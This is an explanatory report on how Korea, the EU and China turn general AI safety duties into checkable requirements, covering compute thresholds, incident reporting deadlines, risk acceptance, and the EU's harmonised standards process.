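# How vague AI safety duties in law become testable technical requirements in Korea, the EU and China

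## What makes a legal safety duty testable?

Laws on artificial intelligence usually state safety duties in general terms, such as managing risk, keeping a system safe or preventing harmful output. A law of this kind is called a framework statute, and later decrees, official notices, guidelines and technical standards specify what a company must do to comply. South Korea, the European Union and China all regulate AI this way. In each, the later documents turn the general duty into something an assessor can check, such as whether a required file exists or whether a large enough share of a system's answers is free of harmful content.

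Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Its Article 32 covers AI systems above a set amount of training computation, usually called "high-performance AI" in English. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) translates the core duty as "identification, assessment, and mitigation of risks throughout the entire AI lifecycle".

The EU's AI Act imposes a comparable duty on providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning AI in listed sensitive uses or in regulated products. Under Article 9(5), providers must reduce risks until the residual risk (what remains after protective measures) "is judged to be acceptable". The European Commission's *Article 9* page gives this text as it stood in July 2026.

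China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, regulate what a service produces. Providers must "uphold the Core Socialist Values", according to the English translation in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023). They must also keep out "fake and harmful information" and content that incites subversion or promotes ethnic hatred, and take "effective measures" against discrimination.

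### The parts of a test

An inspector with only these texts would have trouble failing anyone, because they don't specify a test. Toy safety rules show how a standard can supply one. European law requires toys to be safe for the children who will play with them. For toys meant for children under three, the standard EN 71-1 turns part of that duty into a test using a metal cylinder 31.7 millimetres wide. The tester drops in each loose piece, including pieces that break off under rough handling. If a piece fits entirely inside without squeezing, the toy fails.

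The toy rule has eight parts: the products it covers (toys for under-threes), the property of concern (choking on small parts), a measure (whether a piece fits), a test method, a sample of toys, a pass level (no piece may fit), someone to judge the result, and a consequence for failing. The three AI duties include only some of these parts.

| Part | Korea, Article 32 | EU, Article 9 | China, Interim Measures |
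|---|---|---|---|
| System covered | Systems above a training-compute level left to a decree | High-risk AI systems | Generative AI services offered to the mainland public |
| Property | "Risks", undefined in the article | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Banned content, discrimination, accuracy and more |
| Measure | None | "Prior defined metrics", unspecified | None |
| Test method | Left to a ministerial notice | Testing before sale, method open | Security assessment under other state rules, for some services |
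| Sample | None | None | None |
| Pass level | None | "Acceptable", plus thresholds without values | None stated |
| Judge | Company reports results to the science ministry | Not named | Provider assesses, regulators inspect |
| Consequence | Orders and fines | Penalties elsewhere in the Act | Warnings, correction orders, suspension of service |

Most of the gaps are in the middle rows. All three laws identify roughly whom they bind and provide some penalty, but none contains a measure, a sample or a usable pass level. The Chinese text implies a pass level of zero because it flatly bans false or harmful content, but no generative model meets that level, so whoever writes the test has to pick another number. The penalties also vary in severity. Park puts Korea's maximum administrative fine at 30 million won, about $20,000, and the ministry has announced a one-year grace period in which it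 will investigate only serious cases, such as loss of life.

### Scope, measurement and acceptance

People who fill these gaps make three kinds of choice, and it helps to keep them apart, because they call for different knowledge.

Scope determines who falls under the duty. Korea's enforcement decree, the presidential decree that fills in the Act, sets the computing threshold of Article 32 at 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations, a count of the arithmetic done in training. For the duty to apply, the system must also use state-of-the-art technology, and its risks must be capable of broadly and significantly affecting life, physical safety or basic rights. Park wrote in early 2026 that no Korean model reached the computing threshold and that probably only a few American ones did. A lower threshold would have brought domestic firms under the duty even if the wording of the duty had stayed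 the same.

The scope of a duty can also stay unclear well after a law takes effect. In August 2026, BSA (2026), a software industry association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, told the Korean ministry that its draft notice on Article 32 did not define "substantial modification". A firm that adapts someone else's model therefore could not tell whether it would take on the whole duty. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026), a ZDNet Korea news report from November 2026, relayed the criticism that it was still unclear who owed which duties under the Act.

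Measurement is the choice of what to test and how. The toy cylinder measures size, which is an imperfect proxy for choking risk. The United States later set a larger minimum size for balls because children had choked on balls that passed the cylinder test. For AI, what is measured can be much less closely related to the harm. The Korean draft notice defines risk as the likelihood that an AI system violates someone's life, bodily safety or basic rights, together with the severity of the possible damage. BSA objected that it was unclear whether a violation of the "body" requires physical injury, and noted that basic rights under the Korean constitution include privacy, property and the choice of occupation. A tester would have to decide which harms count before measuring the risk.

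*Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), China's national standard for generative AI, lists 31 types of safety risk. It measures the qualified rate, which is the share of sampled content that shows none of these risks.

Acceptance means deciding how much risk may remain. The Chinese standard requires a qualified rate of at least 90 percent, so up to one in ten sampled outputs may show a listed risk.

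In practice these choices affect one another, which is easiest to overlook when choosing the sample. A 90 percent pass level means little without knowing which questions the tester asks, because a service that almost never errs on ordinary questions may err often on questions written to provoke errors. The number of questions also matters. Suppose a service gives clean answers 89 percent of the time. With a 90 percent pass level, it has about a 17 percent chance of passing on 1,000 randomly drawn questions and about a 45 percent chance on 100. An engineer who shortens the test to save money also makes it more lenient for services just below the pass level.

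### Process and threshold requirements

Some checkable rules have no pass level in this sense. EU toy law also requires manufacturers to analyse a toy's chemical, mechanical, electrical and other hazards before selling it, and to keep the analysis on file. An inspector can verify that the analysis exists and covers the required hazards. This is a process requirement, which means the manufacturer must carry out a procedure, whatever its result. The cylinder test is a threshold requirement, because the toy itself must reach a stated value. A toy could meet either requirement without meeting the other, and even a dangerous toy could have a complete hazard analysis on file.

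Article 32 in Korea and Article 9 in the EU consist mostly of process requirements. Article 9(8) combines a process requirement with a numerical one. Providers must test against "probabilistic thresholds" that they fix in advance, but the Act sets no values and nobody has yet said what they should be. The Chinese standard contains both numerical limits and process requirements. Besides the 90 percent rule, it bars developers from training on data from a source if more than 5 percent of the source's content is illegal or unhealthy. Its process requirements include training and examining the people who label data, and checking regularly for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change how a model behaves.

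The usual complaint about process requirements is that they produce paperwork. 김 and 오마르 (2025) argue in *통합적 접근의 명암*, a report from the Washington think tank ITIF, that Korea's process-centred reporting duties are more likely to add administrative burden than real accountability. They wrote four months before the Act took effect, so this is a prediction rather than a finding, but the worry is reasonable because a company can document a risk thoroughly and then leave it in place.

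Thresholds have weaknesses too, because developers tune products to the test, and a number that made sense for one generation of models may be far too easy or irrelevant for the next. When nobody yet knows which number tracks the harm, a process requirement at least obliges the company to look for hazards that the rule's drafters did not foresee. It also leaves records that someone could later use to set a threshold.

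### What "acceptable" means

The EU's phrase about acceptable residual risk comes from product safety. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guide for people who write safety standards, defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Tolerable risk, which the guide equates with acceptable risk, is the level people accept in a given context based on the current values of society. Safety is freedom from intolerable risk, so a safe product by this definition still carries some risk.

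ISO 14971, the standard for medical devices, turns these definitions into a procedure. The manufacturer first writes down risk acceptability criteria, the rules for judging whether a risk may stay as it is. It then identifies hazards, estimates the probability and severity of each harm, compares the estimates with the criteria, reduces any risk that is too high and estimates it again. Finally, it makes the acceptance decision, judging whether the remaining risk is low enough for release. The manufacturer must set the acceptable risk levels itself because ISO 14971 doesn't specify any. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft European standard written to support the AI Act's risk management rules, follows the same pattern. It requires providers to set objective criteria but doesn't specify acceptable risk levels.

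*Acceptable Risk* (1981), by Baruch Fischhoff, Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues, makes the classic argument that better measurement would not produce the missing level. It argues that people choose among options, each with its own risks, costs and benefits, and strictly speaking never accept a risk by itself. A drug that damages the liver of one patient in a thousand may be a good choice against a fatal disease and a terrible one against headaches. The probability of harm is the same in both cases, so it cannot be what makes the risk acceptable.

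Fischhoff and colleagues then examined three ways of reaching an answer and found that none was sufficient or free of value judgments. The first relies on the professional judgment of technical experts, who know the system well but have no special standing to decide how to weigh other people's losses. The second uses the risks society has tolerated in the past as a guide, which assumes that people knew about those risks and had a real choice. The third uses formal analysis, such as weighing costs against benefits in money. This makes the reasoning visible, but the analyst still has to decide whose costs count and how much.

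Testing can establish how often a hiring system wrongly rejects qualified women compared with qualified men, and what it would cost to narrow the gap. It can also rule out a design that is both riskier and more expensive than an alternative with the same benefits, but it cannot settle how large a gap applicants should have to bear for a cheaper or faster system. The definition of risk raises a similar problem because "combining" probability and severity means deciding how ten thousand lost job interviews compare with one death. The AI Act makes such comparisons harder to avoid by covering fundamental rights as well as health and safety.

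One response is to give better instructions to whoever decides whether a risk is acceptable. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, an article on the drafts of the law, calls the Commission's original approach, which required "any" residual risk to be judged acceptable, unworkable. It argues for considerations of reasonableness and cost–benefit, more stakeholder involvement and guidance from regulators. These changes would constrain the value judgment and make more of it visible, but someone would still have to make it.

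### Why legislatures leave the details to others

The most obvious reason to leave technical detail out of an act is that a government can revise a decree far more quickly than a parliament can amend an act. Another is that few legislators know how to sample the output of a language model. Vague wording also helps a bill pass, because parties that would never agree on a number can all vote for a word like "acceptable".

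Korean lawmakers had introduced nineteen AI bills before a committee merged them in November 2024. At the final committee stage, the chairman proposed passing the law first and resolving any "unfinished or incomplete parts" by amendment. Park also blames the science ministry, which he says had bureaucratic reasons to prefer speed over quality. *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다* (이, 2026) reports that a study group on reforming the Act had begun drafting articles by September 2026.

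The standard objection to delegation is that it weakens accountability. Voters can remove a legislator who accepts too much risk, but they cannot remove ministry staff or a standards committee, and few of them will read a technical annex. Delegates can also change the substance of a law while appearing only to explain it. Park argues that this happened in Korea, where the ministry used its rulemaking, instead of seeking an amendment, to turn a regime for people affected by AI into one for "users". In his example, a company that buys a hiring system counts as a protected user, but the job applicant it evaluates does not. Park is not a neutral observer, because he chaired a group that drafted amendments to the Act, and the Act itself already refers to users in several places. Even so, his example shows that a definition in a guideline can affect whom a law protects.

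Defenders of delegation can reply that the legislature is always free to take a decision back, that public consultation can replace some of the missing control, and that pass marks written into a statute would soon be out of date. These answers seem strong for measurement, where specialists know more than anyone else. They are much weaker for acceptance, because knowing how to test a system gives an engineer no better claim than a job applicant or a patient to decide how much risk is acceptable.

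China fits this account only partly, because regulators rather than legislators wrote the Interim Measures. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published a draft for comment in April 2023 and issued the Measures with six other agencies that July, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). The Measures are based on earlier statutes such as the Cybersecurity Law, and Article 16 in turn directs government departments to write further rules for particular types of service.

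The documents below the general duties differ in legal force as well as detail. Korean notices set out how companies must carry out a duty, while Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes the guidelines as interpretive rather than binding. In the EU, a harmonised standard is written at the Commission's request and cited in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows one is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. In China, the main reference was a technical document from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, called *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), until the national standard replaced it.

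| Step | Korea | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | AI Basic Act | AI Act | Cybersecurity Law and related statutes |
| Government instrument | Enforcement decree | Commission request for standards | Interim Measures |
| Detailed requirements | Ministerial notices | Harmonised standards for high-risk AI systems; code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models | TC260 technical document, then national standard GB/T 45654-2025 |
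| Help with applying them | Guidelines | Commission guidelines | Reference test methods in the standard's appendix |
| What an assessor can examine | Results that companies submit to the ministry | Risk management file and test records | Safety assessment that accompanies the filing with the internet regulator |

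## How does Korea turn its AI Basic Act into duties that can be checked?

Korea's AI Basic Act has two sets of safety duties. Article 32 covers high-performance AI, meaning systems above the training-compute threshold. Articles 33 to 35 cover high-impact AI, meaning systems that are used in listed fields, such as hiring and medical devices, and can significantly affect life, safety or basic rights. A large chatbot might fall under only the first set, and a small program that screens job applications under only the second. For each set, an enforcement decree, a ministerial notice and a guideline add detail to the Act.

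The Ministry of Science and ICT released a draft decree on September 8, 2025. Drafts of two notices and five guidelines followed nine days later, according to Bae, Kim & Lee's *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines Under the Framework Act* (2025). The Act and the decree took effect on January 22, 2026. The ministry issued its Article 32 guideline the same day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology adopted guidelines*.

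The notice for Article 32 took longer and was still a draft in late August 2026, when the software industry association BSA filed its comments. So for at least seven months, developers of the most powerful systems had a statutory duty, a threshold and some non-binding advice, but not the binding notice that is supposed to specify how to comply.

### The computing threshold

The decree's figure of 10<sup>26</sup> operations is a total for the whole of training. Some English accounts, including Min's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, give it as operations "per second", a speed that no existing computer comes close to. A hundred thousand AI chips, each performing 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, would reach the total in about 29 days.

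Engineers often estimate training compute with a simple formula:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. These add up to the 6. Three invented models illustrate where the Korean threshold falls.

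| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 6% |
| 400 billion | 40 trillion | 9.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 96% |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 120% |

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only the parameters used. If the trillion-parameter model in the table used 50 billion parameters per token, its training compute would fall to 6 × 10<sup>24</sup>, far below the threshold.

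The formula is one of several permitted ways to measure compute. According to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, a law firm's summary of the September 2025 drafts, the draft guideline said a developer could calculate the figure theoretically, estimate it from empirical or statistical data, or derive it from hardware logs. These methods will rarely agree exactly. For the 400-billion-parameter model, a 5 percent discrepancy would determine whether Article 32 could apply.

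The draft notice also counts all computation related to training, including data preparation and fine-tuning (further training to adapt a model to a particular use). But developers may leave out computation that did not "substantially contribute" to better performance. BSA complained that the draft does not define this phrase. A developer near the computation threshold could argue, for example, that abandoned training runs contributed nothing.

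Fine-tuning can place the duty on a company that did little of the training. Suppose a second company trains the 400-billion-parameter model further, using 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about 5 percent of the original amount. This brings the total to 1.01 × 10<sup>26</sup>, above the threshold. Under the draft, a company whose substantial modification brings an AI system within Article 32 takes on the whole duty, including for risks that arose in the original training. BSA objected that such a company usually cannot see the original training data or test results. The original developer can see them, but it owes nothing under Article 32 because its own training stayed below the threshold.

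BSA proposed limiting the second company's duty to the risks its own changes create. This would be fairer to that company but would leave nobody responsible under Article 32 for the risks of the original model. Requiring the original developer to hand over its test results would deal with the problem more directly.

A system above the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold must also meet two other conditions before the duty applies, one on state-of-the-art technology and one on broad and significant risk. Neither has a numerical threshold, so a developer could still argue that its system falls outside the duty. The Act's confirmation procedure, in Article 33, would not settle the argument because it applies to high-impact AI.

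It is unclear whether the ministry has officially treated any model as covered. Park estimated in early 2026 that probably only a few American models were covered, but others may have crossed the computing threshold since then.

### What developers above the threshold must do

Developers must manage risks throughout an AI system's life, set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the ministry. The September 2025 drafts set a timetable for these duties. According to Baker Botts, the first submission is due three months after confirmation, another is due within one month of a material change or a new risk, and submissions are annual after that.

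The draft guideline added good practices for monitoring, handling incidents and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system behave dangerously. Baker Botts' summary mentions no minimum number of attacks and no limit on how many may succeed. A developer could presumably find that many attacks succeed and still follow the guideline, provided it responded to those findings.

Incident reporting is much easier to check. Under the August 2026 draft notice, a company must tell the ministry about a safety incident within 24 hours of learning of it. It must report on its first response within seven days of that initial report and submit a final report within 15 days. The final report must give the cause, the extent of the damage, the follow-up measures and a plan to prevent a recurrence. An inspector could verify most of this from dates and documents.

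The deadlines still depend on what counts as an incident. The draft covers cases where an AI failure or similar event causes a risk to materialise or seriously harms public safety. BSA said the 24 hours could start when a company first suspects an incident, reasonably believes one has happened, or confirms one. It also warned companies might assess fewer risks to have fewer incidents to report. That worry seems somewhat overstated, because the draft defines risk by the possible harm to people, not by a company's own list. A company that looked for fewer risks would still have to report incidents, although the ministry might find it harder to show that the company knew.

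BSA would prefer to limit reporting to specific serious harms, such as death, serious injury or major property damage. This would make reportable incidents easier to recognise but exclude discrimination and privacy violations. BSA cites the EU's AI Act as a model, but the EU definition of a serious incident includes breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights.

BSA has a stronger case that Korea departs from rules elsewhere when it comes to timing. The Korean draft sets a 24-hour deadline for every reportable incident. The EU generally allows 15 days for reporting serious incidents with high-risk systems, ten when someone may have died and two for the most widespread or disruptive cases. California's law on frontier AI also allows 15 days, and requires a report within 24 hours only when there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

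Neither Article 32 nor BSA's account of the decree and the draft notice specifies an acceptable level of risk. BSA objected to the reporting deadlines, so it would probably have objected to a numerical safety limit too if there were one. The closest requirement is that the final incident report cover the removal of residual risk. Read literally, removing the risk is stricter than reducing it to an acceptable level, but this requirement applies only after an incident.

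### Which systems count as high-impact

The ministry's Korean guideline on the duties of high-impact operators, *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*, lists ten fields:

- energy supply
- drinking water production
- health care
- medical devices
- nuclear facilities
- biometric analysis for criminal investigation or arrest
- hiring and loan screening
- transport
- decisions by public bodies that affect public services
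- student assessment from early childhood to secondary school

The system must also be one that may seriously affect or endanger someone's life, physical safety or basic rights. If a hospital uses AI to read scans and to order stationery, only the scan-reading system would plausibly qualify. The Act allows the decree to add fields, but Min reports that the ministry chose not to add any in the draft.

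A separate guideline helps companies judge whether an effect is serious enough. Baker Botts says it gives criteria for each sector, with worked examples. This is more practical than a single numerical cut-off, since the effects of a wrong loan decision and a fault in a nuclear plant are hard to measure on one scale. It also means that two careful companies could reach different answers about similar systems.

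The company first uses the guideline to decide whether its system is high-impact. If it remains unsure, it can ask the science minister to confirm. The operator guideline describes this request as optional. A company that already considers its system high-impact can start carrying out the duties without it. The minister may consult an expert committee, and Baker Botts notes that the courts would ultimately resolve disputes.

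The procedure for confirming whether a system is high-impact works well for a cautious company that wants legal certainty. But if a company wrongly decides that its system is not high-impact, nothing in the procedure alerts the ministry. A company with a doubtful case also has some reason not to ask, since the answer may create duties that it could otherwise claim not to have known about. It is unclear whether the minister issued any confirmation decisions during 2026.

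### Who carries the high-impact duties

The Act distinguishes companies that develop AI from companies that use someone else's AI to offer a product or service. For example, a recruitment platform might buy a finished screening tool and offer it to employers. If the tool's developer has already met the duties on risk management, explanation and user protection, then under the decree the platform counts as having met them too. This no longer applies if the platform makes a significant functional change to the tool.

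Under the operator guideline, the test for such a change is whether the result is still recognisably the same AI, considering its performance, safety, purpose, field of use and reliability. A platform that builds its own screening tool on a general-purpose model has created a different AI, so it becomes the developer of a high-impact system and takes on a developer's duties.

Under the decree, a platform that relies on the relief can ask the developer for the material it needs to meet its duties, but the developer only has to make an effort to cooperate. If the developer refuses, the platform may struggle to find out whether the earlier work on risk was done well.

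### What high-impact operators must do

Article 34 requires operators to have a risk management plan, a plan for explaining results, a user protection plan, human oversight and records of these measures. A national AI committee can add measures. The decree requires operators to publish the main points of the three plans and the name and contact details of whoever oversees the system, though they may withhold trade secrets. They must also keep evidence of their measures for five years.

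The documents below the decree have much less legal force. Article 34(2) lets the minister set out the details in a notice and "recommend" that operators follow it. This notice is therefore weaker than the one for Article 32, which BSA describes as binding. The guideline is not binding either, although it often uses the word "must". An inspector who finds that a company ignored it would still need to show a breach of the Act or the decree.

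The risk management duty shows how each level adds detail. The Act requires operators to establish and run a plan. The notice, as the guideline quotes it, adds that the plan must include a policy and an organisation to carry it out, that it must apply throughout the system's life, and that operators must update it regularly and record the changes. The guideline divides the work into planning, identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and improving the policy. It also provides self-check questions for each stage.

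In the hiring case, the developer would identify the risk that the tool unfairly rejects disabled applicants, then estimate how serious and frequent those rejections are. It might retrain the model or send doubtful cases to a human recruiter, and would then check whether the change had worked. Under the guideline, the developer should try to reduce any remaining risk to an allowable level, and the checklist includes a question on whether it has reached that level. The guideline's risk management chapter doesn't set a level or give a method for choosing one.

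Operators may respond to a risk by eliminating, mitigating, monitoring or accepting it. The guideline reserves acceptance for minor risks and describes it as knowingly leaving a risk in place to pursue an opportunity, such as launching a new product or service. With the hiring tool, the company gets the opportunity while applicants bear the risk, but the guideline's description of acceptance does not require the company to ask them.

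The guideline includes one scoring method, which the Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), a Korean standards body, designed for general-purpose AI. Assessors give a risk one to three points on each of three scales and multiply the results, so the score runs from 1 to 27. The first scale covers whether the AI follows its goals and respects human rights and social values. The second covers whether the harm would appear in the short, medium or long term, and the third covers how widely it would spread.

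The guideline's description of this method sets no score above which a company must act. It also includes no separate scale for probability, even though the guideline defines risk partly by how likely the harm is. Multiplying the scores also builds in a value judgment, because if two risks score the same on the first two scales, a harm confined to a small group (1 point) gets a third of the total for a worldwide harm (3 points). Someone assessing a tool that fails disabled applicants might reasonably reject that weighting.

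Companies that build on an open-source model also often know little about how it was made. The guideline advises them to check the model's documentation and user community for known weaknesses, and to focus on testing how the system responds to different inputs. This is sensible advice on how to test, but it again leaves the company to decide what counts as a pass.

### Explanation, oversight and impact assessment

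The duty to explain results applies only as far as technically possible. Operators should cover the final result, the main criteria behind it and an overview of the training data. Under the notice, they decide what users need to know. The guideline suggests explaining individual decisions that materially affect someone's rights, and giving more general explanations for less important outputs.

One of its examples is a tool that looks for signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. The sample explanation reports a probability of at least 90 percent, describes the pattern in the image that led to the result, and warns that the tool may be less accurate for rare diseases. The 90 percent is the tool's estimate for one patient, not a minimum accuracy that the tool must reach.

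User protection covers both development and operation. Baker Botts' account of the draft notice lists secure data handling, tests of unusual situations, real-time monitoring, and ways for users to give feedback and obtain compensation. Human oversight includes the ability to interrupt a system or return it to an earlier version. Under the guideline, nobody has to watch the system around the clock, and operators choose constant or occasional intervention according to the risk.

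Article 35 sets a softer duty on impact assessment. Operators of high-impact AI must "make efforts" to assess the effects on basic rights before offering a product or service, according to the law firm Cooley. The operator guideline recommends making the assessment part of risk management. A company that skips the assessment could probably defend itself by showing that it had tried to do one, and it is not obliged to stop at any level of harm to basic rights.

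| Duty | What an inspector can check | Acceptable level of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management, high-performance AI | Results submitted to the ministry | None in Article 32; left to the developer |
| Incident response, high-performance AI | Reports after 24 hours, 7 days and 15 days, under the draft notice | None for release; final report covers removal of residual risk |
| Risk management, high-impact AI | Published main points, responsible staff, record of changes | "Allowable", left to the operator |
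| Explanation | Published plan and overview of training data | None; operator decides what to explain |
| User protection | Published plan | None in the Act or decree |
| Human oversight | Name and contact details of the person responsible | None; operator chooses the degree of oversight |
| Records | Evidence from the past five years | None; the duty concerns documents |
| Impact assessment | Signs that the operator made an effort | None; left to the operator |

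### Fines, the grace period and changes in 2026

According to Cooley, a company can be fined up to 30 million won for failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a domestic representative, disobeying a corrective order or refusing an inspection. A poor risk management plan is not on the list. The ministry would first have to order the company to correct the plan, and could fine the company only if it disobeyed.

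The maximum fine is tiny for large companies. Foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a domestic representative if they meet any of several criteria, such as annual revenue above one trillion won. For a company just above that threshold, the maximum fine is about 0.003 percent of annual revenue. The ministry's power to suspend a service that threatens safety is probably a stronger deterrent, because a suspension could cost far more.

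When it announced the draft decree, the Ministry of Science and ICT promised a grace period on fines of at least one year and support to help companies comply. Counting from the day the Act took effect, the grace period runs until at least January 22, 2027. The Act's duties still apply during this time. It is unclear whether the ministry issued any corrective orders under the Act in 2026.

The National Assembly passed an amendment to the Act on December 30, 2025, before the Act had taken effect, and the remaining parts of the amendment were due to come into force on July 21, 2026, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. The changes the firm describes mostly concern promoting the industry, including the wider use of AI in the public sector. A draft change to the decree in May 2026 dealt with AI products that should receive priority in public procurement and widened the definition of people who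 have difficulty using AI to include job seekers, farmers and others.

The safety duties may still change. The ministry set up its study group on reforming the Act in March 2026. BSA, which takes part, expects the group to consider whether training compute is still a suitable criterion, whether Article 32 should apply to models or to complete systems, and which companies should bear the duty. BSA asked the ministry to postpone the Article 32 notice until the group had finished, so that companies would not build procedures for rules that might soon change. A delay would leave developers with a duty but no binding instructions on how to meet it.

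### Is the regime mostly symbolic?

Min, a privacy lawyer, argued in 2025 that the draft decree made the Act's regulatory functions "largely symbolic". He pointed to the small fines, the grace period, the unchanged list of fields and a computing threshold ten times the EU's. He also criticised the relief for companies that use another developer's AI, saying it freed most businesses from significant responsibility.

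The criticism of the fines holds up well, but the criticism of the relief is less convincing. Under the decree, the relief covers risk management, explanation and user protection, but not human oversight or record-keeping, and it ends after a significant change to the system. The recruitment platform would still need someone to oversee its tool. Min also wrote before the August 2026 draft notice, which sets a 24-hour deadline that is hard to call minimal.

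The ministry defends its light approach by arguing that companies should learn to manage risk without unnecessary burdens on innovation. In the operator guideline, it praises voluntary, flexible risk management for encouraging companies to take responsibility instead of only forcing them to comply. The decree also avoids duplication by recognising equivalent measures that companies have already taken under other laws. There is a good case for a light approach in the first year, when few companies have experience with the duties and any single risk limit across ten very different fields would be arbitrary.

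But that is mainly an argument against setting numerical limits too early. It doesn't explain why the ministry should be slow to check whether companies have carried out the procedures. The ministry could check whether a company has a risk management plan, for example, without knowing the right level of risk.

Critics raised a different complaint at a legal forum in June 2026, DigitalToday reported. They said that Korean security rules assume defenders can block intrusions, and that such rules do not work against systems like Anthropic's Mythos, which can find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own. Article 32 could require the developer of such a system to assess this danger if the system met all three conditions, but it would do little for a Korean company already under attack.

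Min expects meaningful oversight to come from Korea's Personal Information Protection Act instead. The ministry's own guideline partly supports this view. According to the guideline, the privacy law lets people refuse certain fully automated decisions or demand human involvement, while the AI Basic Act requires companies to give explanations to users. The privacy law may therefore be more useful to a job applicant rejected by a fully automated system, especially if, as Park argues, the applicant does not count as a "user" under the AI Basic Act.

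## How do the EU's rules for high-risk AI become technical standards?

While Korea leaves the detail of its AI duties to a ministry, the EU leaves most of the detail of its rules for high-risk AI systems to two private bodies, the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrical counterpart, CENELEC. Their members are national standards organisations, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR.

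The EU has regulated many products this way since 1985. Before then, governments tried to write technical details into laws and had to agree on them unanimously, which could take many years. Under the "New Approach" adopted that year, a law states only essential requirements, and European standards, such as the one that defines the toy cylinder, supply the technical detail. The AI Act applies the same method to software that screens job applicants, marks exams or assesses borrowers' credit.

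### From request to citation

The European Commission starts the process by sending CEN and CENELEC a formal request that lists what the standards must cover. According to the Commission's published answers on AI standards, the request for the AI Act lists ten areas: risk management, data quality, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

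JTC 21, the joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up for AI in June 2021, drafts the standards. Experts join it through their national standards organisations. When a draft is ready, those organisations collect comments and vote on it in a public enquiry. JTC 21 then revises the draft, and the national organisations hold a final vote, although CEN and CENELEC have decided that some delayed AI standards may skip it.

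A standard published by CEN and CENELEC gains special legal effect only when the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Before citing it, the Commission must assess the standard against the Act and its own request. Once the standard is cited, providers who follow it benefit from the presumption of conformity.

By October 2026 only one AI Act standard, EN 18286, had completed all these steps. It covers quality management, meaning the internal procedures a company uses to make sure its products comply. Lumenova AI (2025), which sells AI governance software, gives the dates of the standard's public enquiry, and the catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) shows when the final vote closed. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert dates the standard's citation to October 14, 2026.

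| Step | Who acts | Dates for EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Commission | May 2023, revised June 2025 |
| Drafting | JTC 21 | Draft ready by October 2025 |
| Public enquiry | National standards organisations, with comments from others | October 30, 2025 to January 22, 2026 |
| Final vote | National standards organisations | Closed June 11, 2026 |
| Publication | CEN and CENELEC | July 2026 |
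| Assessment and citation | Commission | Cited October 14, 2026 |

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication in July. Some accounts, including the European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act*, date the publication to October, which is when the standard was cited. The process took almost three and a half years from the first request to the citation.

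### Why a voluntary standard carries legal weight

Companies do not have to follow harmonised standards, but the presumption of conformity gives them a strong reason to do so. The European Commission says the presumption shifts the burden of proof to public authorities. For example, if an authority suspects that a hiring tool is not accurate enough, but the provider followed a cited standard on accuracy, the authority has to show that the tool still breaches the Act. A provider that used its own method would have to explain why that method was good enough.

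The presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that the standard covers. Each cited standard has an annex that matches its clauses to the Act's requirements. Following EN 18286 therefore helps a company show that its quality management is adequate, but not that its hiring tool is accurate. An authority can also find that a system breaks the law even though it follows a standard, because the standard was deficient.

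The EU's Court of Justice explained the legal status of these standards in *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016). James Elliott Construction had laid crushed stone from Irish Asphalt under a youth centre in Dublin. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can make it swell, and the building's floors and ceilings cracked. The builder spent about €1.5 million on repairs and sued the supplier. The dispute involved a European standard for such stone, so Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret the standard.

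The Court held that it could, because a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal is part of EU law. A private organisation had written the standard, but the Commission had requested it and monitored the work, and the citation gave it legal effects. The Court found that the standard had these effects even though companies could prove compliance by other means.

The Court also held that the standard did not bind the Irish courts when they decided whether the supplier had broken its contract, and that the presumption in the EU's product law did not settle whether the stone was of merchantable quality. By the same reasoning, a vendor that followed every AI standard could probably still lose if an employer sued for breach of contract because the hiring tool it bought did not work.

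### What the Commission controls

If these standards are part of EU law, a public official should be accountable for their content. The European Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, that it was not responsible for the standards' technical content. The European Ombudsman then asked how this fitted with the *James Elliott* ruling. The Commission replied that it had a duty to monitor the drafting in detail and check the final text, but was "not empowered to interfere in the drafting of the standards on substance".

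The Commission can insist that a standard match the law, but once it does, the Commission cannot dictate the standard's technical content. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers with JTC 21. They attend meetings, explain the Act and comment on drafts, but they have no vote and do not write the text.

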